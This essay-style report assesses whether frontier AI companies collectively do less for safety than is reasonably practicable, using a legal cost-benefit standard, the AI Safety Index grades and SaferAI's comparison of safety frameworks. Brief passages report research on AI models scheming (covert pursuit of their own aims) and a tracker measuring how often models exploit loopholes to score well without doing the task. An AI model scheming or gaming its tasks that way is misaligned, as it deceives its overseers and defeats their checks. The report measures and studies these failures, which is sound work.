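# Do Frontier AI Developers, Taken Together, Do Less for Safety Than Is Practicable?

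## What would show that a whole industry's safeguards fall short?

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models are general-purpose, so one that drafts letters can also write software, explain laboratory methods or work through a long task with little supervision. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) name three main dangers to the public: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. At the time, they considered loss of control the most speculative. They add that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions inside a few companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

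A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance or size of such harm. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict who may use it and watch for misuse after release. They can also guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, since anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most leading companies also publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks.

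Evidence that the industry's safeguards are weak does not show that better ones were practicable, though critics often treat the two findings as one. Some problems have no known solution, however much a company spends, and a company can fail to solve one of these without having neglected anything. The claim that frontier developers do less for safety than is practicable therefore needs a standard for what counts as practicable, and workplace safety law has had one since 1949.

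### Edwards and the inequality

The standard comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a Court of Appeal case about a timberman who was killed when the side of an underground road gave way in a British coal mine. Statute required the mine owner to keep the roof and sides of every such road secure unless it could prove that this was not "reasonably practicable". The owner failed to prove this. According to CASCAIDr's summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the defect was hidden, but the owner's officials had never considered whether to support this road, even though more than half the existing roads already had artificial support.

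Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused from acting only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

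The judges wrote no formula, but their reasoning fits into one line. A firm must take a measure unless

C > D × Δp × H

where C is the cost of the measure, Δp the amount by which it lowers the probability of the harm, and H the value of the harm in the same units as the cost. Δp × H is then the expected benefit. D, the disproportion factor, is the number of times the cost may exceed that benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs $30 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by one in ten thousand. Its expected benefit is $10 million a year. A firm that weighed costs and benefits evenly, with D at 1, would leave the measure out. With D at 5 the ceiling is $50 million, and the firm has to take it.

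Nobody has fixed the value of D. In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), told its inspectors that D should rise with the risk, but conceded that no authoritative case settles the point and that it had no algorithm to offer. HSE has since archived those guidelines, and in June 2025 it had them under review. Some judges doubt that the disproportion has to be gross. In Baker v Quantum Clothing, a 2011 case about hearing loss among knitting workers, the majority of the UK Supreme Court thought an ordinary disproportion was enough, as Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reported. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, thought the stricter test was an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, according to the trade magazine SHP. On that view, D is close to 1 and the standard is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A finding against an industry is therefore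 safest when the measure would be required even with D at 1.

HSE includes in C the costs of installation, operation and maintenance, any productivity lost as a direct result, and temporary shutdowns, and it subtracts whatever the firm gains from the measure. It leaves out the firm's ability to pay, so a struggling company and a rich one face the same standard. For a frontier developer, C would include engineers' time, computing power and slower research. HSE's list doesn't include falling behind a rival, the cost that AI companies worry about most. Precautions can also make a product less useful to its users. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) points out that courts judging negligence weigh a precaution's effect on the usefulness of the activity. It gives the example of speed limits: a limit of 5 km per hour would save lives but defeat the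 purpose of driving. A filter that refuses every question about viruses has the same drawback.

Δp should be a net figure. Under HSE's guidance, any risk that a measure transfers to other people is subtracted from its benefit. A block on cybersecurity questions would need that correction if it also stopped defenders from repairing their systems. Koessler and colleagues raise the harder problem of choosing a baseline. If each firm measures its own contribution to risk against a world in which rivals release equally dangerous models, each can call its contribution small, and all of them can act recklessly on that basis. For a claim about an industry, it makes more sense to ask how far the risk would fall if every firm took the measure.

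The test works only if H, the severity of the harm, is finite. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who bring methods from older safety-critical industries to frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make H infinite. They suggest that reasonable practicability eases this difficulty, because a firm may stop once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate. But if H is infinite, so is the right-hand side of the inequality, whatever the value of D, and a firm must take every measure that has any effect, whatever it costs. One definition of catastrophe that they cite, thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, would already be large enough to justify considerable spending if the probabilities were known. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of those probabilities are still highly unreliable.

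The calculation must also rest on what could be foreseen before a disaster. In slides on the principle, Bampton (2025) quotes a line from Edwards that has the owner make the computation at a time "anterior to the accident". A missing safeguard that looks obvious after a breach counts against a developer only if the developer could have foreseen the danger.

### Stricter and looser yardsticks

A stricter standard would be to reduce risks "as far as possible", which the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act would have required of providers of high-risk AI systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that someone can always add one more measure, so the phrase sets no limit. They point to medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on the same words and left no room for economic considerations. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate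 document. A standard that nobody can fully meet would also make the claim that frontier developers fall short true by definition, and therefore uninteresting.

Another approach is to limit the total risk. American aviation rules, for instance, limit the probability of certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour. Applying such a limit to AI would require a trustworthy estimate of the total risk from a model, whereas the inequality requires only an estimate of how much one measure would change that risk. That is an advantage, but it means that a finding doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable. A company may have taken every reasonably practicable measure and still be running a risk that the public should refuse, or it may have skipped a cheap precaution against a danger that was already small.

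Judging a company by what its peers do is the looser test, and it lets an industry set its own standard. In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them could have avoided the storm if they had carried working radios, but only one coastal line then supplied radios to its tugs. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable, because an adequate radio was cheap and reliable and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting it.

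HSE likewise says in its guidance that a universal practice in an industry is not necessarily a good one, and that new technology can raise the standard. Requiring the "state of the art" does little to avoid the circularity of judging an industry by its own practices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found the phrase so vague that, for medical devices, it seemed to mean little more than current good practice among manufacturers.

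Common practice is still some defence when an official body has endorsed it. In the knitting case, a government code of 1972 recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels, and Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, explains that the Supreme Court let the average employer rely on that code until the late 1980s. It held two companies to an earlier date because they had understood by 1983 that noise below that limit was harming some workers. Frontier developers are poorly placed to claim the average employer's protection, since they test their own models and often know more about the dangers than any outsider. They also have less of a code to rely on because, as Feakins and colleagues note, frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards from which other sectors derive their safety requirements.

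Most frontier developers have no general legal duty framed in terms of reasonable practicability. Edwards interpreted a British mining statute, and the EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models use different wording. American negligence law comes closer. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the tugboat case to frontier AI and argue that voluntary standards could carry weight in court, because American judges look to reasonable practice over common practice. But a negligence suit normally follows an injury, so it would usually come too late to prevent a catastrophe. This report uses reasonable practicability as a standard of judgment. A company that falls below it has done less than it should have, but has not necessarily broken the law.

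### Gap, availability and proportion

In Edwards, the mine owner had to prove that support was impracticable, and failing to offer evidence counted against him. An accusation against a whole industry has no defendant, so whoever makes it has to prove it. The evidence must establish three things.

A critic must name a better measure than those firms already take. Proof that a safeguard fails is not enough, because the best available alternative might fail too. The critic also needs evidence of what companies do, because a safety framework records what a company has promised, and the company may do more or less than that.

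There must be availability: firms could have the better measure now. Evidence of it comes in several forms.

- A rival uses the measure. This is usually the strongest evidence, since the rival works with similar technology and sells to similar customers, though the match can be imperfect. A company that publishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, cannot rely on a filter that runs on its own servers.
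- Another industry uses it. Makers of aviation software have to document and trace their work through the whole life of a program, and Kierans and colleagues propose that AI developers learn from them. Some methods will travel badly. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how software behaves, to struggle with large neural networks.
- A published design exists. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, on a training method that cut the rate of scheming (covert pursuit of a model's own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. Results like that show that a technique works under test. They leave open how well it holds up in ordinary use, and how far a lower rate in tests lowers the probability of a catastrophe.
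- The firm says it could. A company that schedules a measure for next year has conceded that the measure is feasible, if not that it is feasible today. Adoption straight after an accident is suggestive too, but the accident may have taught the company something it had no way of knowing before.

Finally, the cost of the measure must not be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In older industries this seldom needs a calculation. HSE's inspectors mostly compare a firm with recognised good practice, assuming that whoever established the practice had already weighed cost against risk. Frontier AI has few recognised standards, so critics have to argue explicitly that a safeguard is proportionate, and they seldom know what it costs. Kierans and colleagues describe the developers' safety practices as highly opaque, and it is also unclear how much staff and computing power a given safeguard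 requires. When a rival adopts the safeguard, that is useful indirect evidence, because a commercial company has considered the cost and accepted it.

Whether a measure is proportionate also depends on when it is introduced. HSE accepts that a measure may be practicable in a new plant but not as an addition to an old one. This is a weak excuse for frontier developers' models, which they replace often, but it may have some merit for data centres and computer networks already in use.

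### Two meanings of a collective shortfall

"The industry falls short" can mean that every firm does less than is reasonably practicable, or that the best firms do well and the rest lag behind. Hand distinguished these situations in the tugboat case. He wrote that some precautions are so imperative that even their "universal disregard" does not excuse omitting them. But only some owners had radios, so the court could say that those owners were right.

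Comparing firms provides most of the evidence needed to show that the laggards fall short, since the leader's conduct shows that a measure is available and suggests that its cost is bearable. Showing that the leader also falls short requires evidence beyond that comparison, such as another industry's practice, a published design or the leader's own admission. But if one company leads on security and another on testing, each lags somewhere, and every firm can fall short of a standard built entirely from measures already in use, known as a peer ceiling.

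How much danger remains also depends on which meaning is true. Good safeguards at the best company do little to stop a person who can get the same help from a less careful one, so an industry whose leading companies have excellent safeguards may still leave the public exposed. It would still be wrong to say that nobody in that industry had taken reasonable care.

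## What do low grades for every company in the AI Safety Index prove?

Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, has asked outside experts to grade leading AI companies. In the fourth edition of its report card, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), no company scored above a C+, and three of the nine failed. Low grades for every major company look like the simplest evidence of an industry-wide shortfall.

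The experts judged the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment covers testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and current harms covers results on public safety tests and the record of incidents. Existential safety covers the companies' plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance includes protection for whistleblowers. The other two domains are the companies' safety frameworks and information sharing. Some of the indicators, such as watermarking and user privacy, have little to do with catastrophic harm.

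### How the panel reached its grades

The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. They gave the evidence to seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain. The institute supplied grading scales based on absolute standards, so a company couldn't earn an A merely by doing better than its rivals. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

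The institute then turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall result. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count as much as the ten on information sharing.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
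| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

These grades come from the institute's table. The institute's text differs from the table in two places, giving OpenAI a C+ overall and listing the highest existential-safety grade as a C-. The table is more reliable, at least for OpenAI, whose score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

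The low grades don't depend on how seriously one takes loss of control. The index covers that danger under existential safety, the weakest domain across the industry. A sceptic might leave this domain out, since Koessler and colleagues considered loss of control the most speculative of the main dangers in 2024. Without it, Anthropic would rise to about 2.9 (a B-), OpenAI to about 2.4 and Google DeepMind to about 2.2, and no other company would reach 1.6.

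In risk assessment, the top three companies all got a C+. Reviewers credited them with documented tests but found omissions that almost every company shared. No company had run human trials on its flagship model to measure uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from using it. However, the evidence sheet for Google DeepMind lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory's uplift trial, which seems to conflict with that finding. Reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that companies had barely examined the risks of using new models internally before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

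### Four editions since 2024

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies and gave Anthropic the top grade, a C. The institute added DeepSeek in *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and Alibaba Cloud in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
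| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

For the six companies in all four editions, the average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, then fell to 1.63. Seven of the eight companies that returned in summer 2026 scored lower than they had in the winter, and only Meta scored higher. The top companies' scores fell only slightly. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C by dropping 0.03 points.

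Differences that small mean little when the index keeps changing. The first edition used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The winter 2025 edition used 35, and the summer 2026 edition used 37. The number of reviewers has varied between six and eight. Companies probably lose more marks than they gain on each of the two newest indicators, which cover serious incidents and military use.

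Some of the bigger moves in the ranking coincide with a company starting or ceasing to answer the survey. Meta skipped it in winter 2025 and answered it in summer 2026, when it rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI did the reverse and fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers also had other reasons to reassess both companies. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, while xAI faced reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children.

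Grades for existential safety have hardly changed. The best was a D+ in 2024, a D in winter 2025 and a D+ again in summer 2026. A Winter 2026 edition may change that, but none had appeared by 2 December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition. The current grades therefore do not reflect the incidents that came to light from July 2026 onwards.

### What the reviewers could not see

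Most of the evidence is what companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The grades can therefore give too little credit to a company that takes precautions without announcing them, and too much to one that exaggerates. The institute also says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. This protection is one of the most important safeguards, but it hardly affects the grades, apart from what companies promise in their frameworks.

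A lack of disclosure probably explains more of the low grades at the bottom of the table than at the top. The four companies that didn't answer the survey hold the four lowest places. Chinese companies also make fewer voluntary commitments, partly because they respond to government rules and draft standards instead. The institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese regulation to reduce any unfairness. Information sharing was the best domain for each of the top three companies, so their openness raised their overall grades.

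Outside tests of the models themselves avoid some of these difficulties. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has launched a public tracker of how models behave when they work autonomously. It measures, among other things, how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tests like these can expose differences that are hidden in a company's own documents, although they reveal little about how the company is run.

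Another worry is that the index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is also an advocate. It wants the index to put "reputational pressure" on companies, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Two of the index's 37 indicators reward cooperation with the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the survey, and the other whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Both are in the same domain, and if reviewers weighted that domain's indicators equally, these two would account for only a thirtieth of the overall grade.

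The choice of reviewers probably matters more. The institute says it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of them share its concern about advanced AI. People who fear a catastrophe may well apply a stricter standard than other experts would. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh grader lowered the averages. A uniformly harsh panel would still rank the companies in roughly the right order, but its grades would be weaker evidence that all of them fall short, since that depends on how strict the panel's standard is.

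Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator measures whether a provider stops users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular purpose). This is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights. In the winter 2025 edition, reviewers also urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights.

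But much of Mistral's low grade has little to do with openness. A company that gives its weights away can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities before release and answer a survey. The controls that honest businesses add also don't protect against someone who downloads the model to cause harm.

### A standard that nobody has met

If the grades are accurate, they show that all nine companies fall short of what a panel of experts considers adequate. But what is adequate can differ greatly from what is reasonably practicable. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Russell asks for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. Like the American aviation rules, this standard limits total risk, so a company could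 miss it despite taking every reasonably practicable precaution.

Nothing suggests that the whole panel applied Russell's figure, but its comments on existential safety raise the same difficulty. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy", and ranked them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". That could be true of a company that has done what it reasonably can about a problem it doesn't know how to solve.

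The panel's technical criticisms strengthen this reading. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can't be the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another objected to relying mainly on alignment, getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. If both are right, the industry's leading methods are insufficient, but that doesn't show that better ones exist. A critic can reply that, in that case, companies should stop building more capable models. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, but how much a company would lose by pausing depends heavily on what its rivals do.

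An absolute scale gives better evidence of what is practicable when at least one company scores well on it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in the 2025 edition. New criteria and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI may explain part of the fall.

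IBM, however, scored 95, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle and xAI got 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the researchers look for. Frontier developers may have more secrets that rivals would want, so the same openness could hurt them more. Even so, the other companies' low scores plainly aren't due to an impossible test. The AI Safety Index has no high score to show that its standards can be met.

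The Future of Life Institute's only statement about cost is a line on its website that introduces the panel's recommendations as ways to improve scores "with relatively modest effort". It gives no estimates. A company can also raise its score without lowering the risk by much. The recommendations differ greatly in difficulty. Five of the nine companies have already published a safety framework, so the other four could presumably do so without great expense, though the benefit would depend on whether they followed their frameworks.

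Reviewers also want the leading companies to replace vague danger thresholds with measurable ones, which is already partly feasible. OpenAI compared its GPT-5.5 model with numerical thresholds it had set in advance for some biology tests. Anthropic relied partly on a senior employee's qualitative judgment when it decided that Claude Opus 4.7 fell below its threshold for automating AI research. Reviewers also ask Anthropic to tie its threshold to an amount of risk, which is much harder while risk estimates remain as unreliable as Koessler and colleagues found them.

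The advice that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before making a model widely available to its staff comes closer to meeting the standard of reasonable practicability. The company already arranges outside tests, so it could presumably complete at least some of them earlier. The main cost would be delay, which would count as lost productivity under HSE's guidance, but neither the institute nor its reviewers estimate how long the delay would be or how much risk earlier testing would remove.

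## Could firms do better by copying one another?

No company has scored well on the AI Safety Index, so the Index's grades can't show that better safeguards are within reach. Comparing companies one measure at a time may give better evidence, because a company with a poor overall grade can still be ahead of its rivals on a single measure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) at SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, compared twelve companies this way in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

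They scored the median company at 18% and the best at 34%. A company that matched the best commitment among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. They call this the peer ceiling and take it as a sign that higher scores are feasible.

All twelve companies had kept the promise they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Six other companies that made the promise, including Mistral and Z.ai, had not. Only five of the twelve counted as leaders in model capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The rest were Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, the South Korean company Naver and the Emirati company G42.

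### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The researchers drew up 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They grouped the criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers finding hazards and working out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers deciding how much risk to accept and setting thresholds for action.
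- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the checks that they still work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each of the twelve companies received a score on each of 65 criteria, for 780 scores in total. A company got 0% if its framework never mentioned the criterion, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A definite commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then checked the results for consistency. They published their reasons for every score, with quotations, so anyone can dispute a score they find unfair.

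Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (16%). Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. These percentages look harsher than the grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, whose panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-. Stelling and colleagues call SaferAI's benchmark aspirational and say it doesn't describe what the industry can currently achieve, so a score of 34% is poor evidence of neglect on its own.

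### How a peer ceiling works

An invented example with three firms and three equally weighted criteria shows the calculation.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Firm B | 0 | 60 | 10 | 23 |
| Firm C | 10 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Peer ceiling | 50 | 60 | 50 | 53 |

Each firm's own score is the average of its row. The ceiling takes the highest number in each column and averages those. With unequal weights, as in the SaferAI study, the formula is

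ceiling = Σ w × (highest score on the criterion)

where w is the criterion's share of the total weight and the sum runs over all the criteria.

The ceiling of 53 shows that more than half of the available marks can be earned, because each part of it comes from a commitment that a competitor has already made. The averages alone don't show this, since all three firms look equally poor, which could mean that the test is too hard for anyone. Even the best firm, Firm B, could more than double its score by adopting commitments that other firms have already made.

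The method does not account for precautions that all the firms have neglected. If all three had copied the same weak framework, for example, the ceiling would equal their average. The ceiling can also be too high, because scoring involves judgment. If the scorers were too generous to one company on one criterion, that score could set the ceiling for the criterion regardless of the eleven others. Including more companies would not correct the error, since a new score can raise the ceiling but cannot lower it.

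### The widest gap is in governance

Stelling and colleagues calculated a ceiling for each dimension.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Overall | 54% | 18% | 36 |

Even among the five leading developers, the median governance score is only 16%, because Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored badly. The gap in governance is therefore not due to the smaller companies. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has the highest ceiling because companies can borrow from banking, nuclear power and aviation, which have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. Analysing frontier AI's risks may require methods that nobody has yet developed. If so, companies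 could close much of the governance gap by adopting existing practices, while progress on risk analysis would have to wait for research.

The scores of the two leading companies on some of the governance criteria show how much each could copy.

| Commitment | Highest score | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 75% | 0% |
| Advisory committee on risk | 90% (OpenAI) | 10% | 90% |
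| Risk committee of the board | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | 25% | 90% |
| Risk committee of managers | 90% (G42) | 0% | 0% |
| External audit | 90% (G42) | 75% | 50% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 25% | 0% |

Under Anthropic's framework, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or deploy models. Under OpenAI's, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do, and the board can reverse management's decision. Either company could add the other's arrangement without a scientific breakthrough.

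Such arrangements mainly require paying salaries and accepting some delay. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a risk office costs $5 million a year and guards against a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of damage. Even with the disproportion factor D at 1, a firm would have to set up the office if it lowered the yearly probability of the catastrophe by one in 20,000. We don't know whether it would. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap could make companies substantially safer, but they assume, without testing it, that better frameworks go with lower risk. The case for copying governance is still fairly strong, because the cost is low enough that a small benefit would justify it.

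### Whose commitments set the ceiling

On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that frontier developers may have something to learn from other companies, or that the others may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company with less capable models may never reach the threshold at which its most expensive promises apply.

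G42 has the best score on several criteria, but SaferAI helped to write its framework, as the researchers disclose, so the wording may fit their criteria unusually well. Without G42, the best score for a risk committee of managers would drop from 90% to 25%, though the best score for external audit would drop only from 90% to 75%. The concern about G42's wording matters less for the other 49 criteria, because at least one of the five leading developers has the top score on each.

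The best commitments also might not work together at one company. In the invented example, each firm bears the cost of one strong commitment, and none has shown that it could afford all three. That excuse is weaker than it sounds, because a firm's ability to pay doesn't count under the standard of reasonable practicability.

A better objection is that some measures overlap. A company that already has an effective advisory group may gain little from a second committee that reads the same reports, and adding one may make it less clear who is responsible. The scoring allows for some of this by giving full marks on certain criteria to companies that reach the same goal in different ways. But a sensible company probably wouldn't copy everything, so 54% is best treated as a rough figure.

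### A promise is not a practice

The study covers only companies' written frameworks, which may leave out precautions the companies take. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which it attacked its own models to discover unexpected dangers. Stelling and colleagues didn't credit such research unless the company's current framework included it, because it might have been a one-off experiment.

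A company may also break its promises. xAI said in its framework that it would share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the document that normally reports them. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of cyber skills. The final version, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out.

The scores also don't measure whether a process is any good. A company can earn marks for a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise. xAI got 50% on leadership's commitment to managing risk, partly for the sentence "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". A rival could easily copy that sentence without making anyone safer.

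This weakens the evidence that a safeguard is available, because a company that has only promised it may not have worked out the cost yet. The promise is stronger evidence if breaking it is expensive. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague. A cautious lawyer might advise against copying a rival's firmest promise even if the company's engineers already meet it.

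There is some evidence that companies copy one another's practices as well as their promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which describes the February 2026 rewrite of its framework, reports that the company put stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, into effect in May 2025 and that these proved feasible. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. Some companies have also installed classifiers much like Anthropic's, which are programs that detect and block requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the industry's model, but the spread of classifiers is still better evidence than any score for a document, because they run on real products.

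Firms have found it easier to copy a framework's outline than its substance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found capability thresholds in nine of them and provisions for accountability in all twelve. Yet few of the accountability provisions commit the company to much, and the median governance score in the SaferAI study is 20%. An April 2026 assessment at UC Berkeley, mentioned in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta differed in how closely they followed high-priority practices.

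### Commitments that companies have withdrawn

SaferAI had published ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported that SaferAI rated risk management at all twelve companies as weak or very weak, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The two companies ranked in the same order in the later study, but two of the leading developers had weakened their frameworks in the meantime.

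In August 2025, xAI revised its safety framework, dropping a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards and changing "would" to "may" in several places. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework removed the names of the three internal councils that had overseen safety decisions. It also replaced a numerical threshold for models that speed up AI research, about twice the 2020–2024 pace, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, but acknowledged that a company may have learned that a commitment was badly designed.

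A withdrawn commitment shows that the company once thought the measure feasible, but experience may have changed its mind. When the company gives no reason, outsiders can't tell whether it did. The peer ceiling excludes earlier versions of companies' frameworks, so it falls if the only company with a strong commitment deletes it. In its first framework, for instance, OpenAI promised a team to identify new categories of risk as they emerged. No company now scores above 10% for seeking out unknown risks, so the ceiling is very low for something a leading developer once promised to do.

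The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework highest, but Anthropic has since rewritten it, and version 3 took effect in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, and turned some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It didn't lower any safeguard already in use, and it added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, it explained its reasons at length.

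Losing the pause commitment would not by itself lower the ceiling, because OpenAI, Meta and xAI also scored 50% on that criterion, the same as Anthropic. They scored no higher because each of their commitments had its own gaps. xAI, for example, said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

### What no framework contains

Even a company at the peer ceiling would miss 46% of the marks, and we can't tell from comparing companies how many of those marks it would be practicable to earn. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than nuclear power or aviation. The field's youth could explain why the ceiling is low, but it explains less well the gap between the median company and the ceiling, since the companies with stronger commitments work in the same field.

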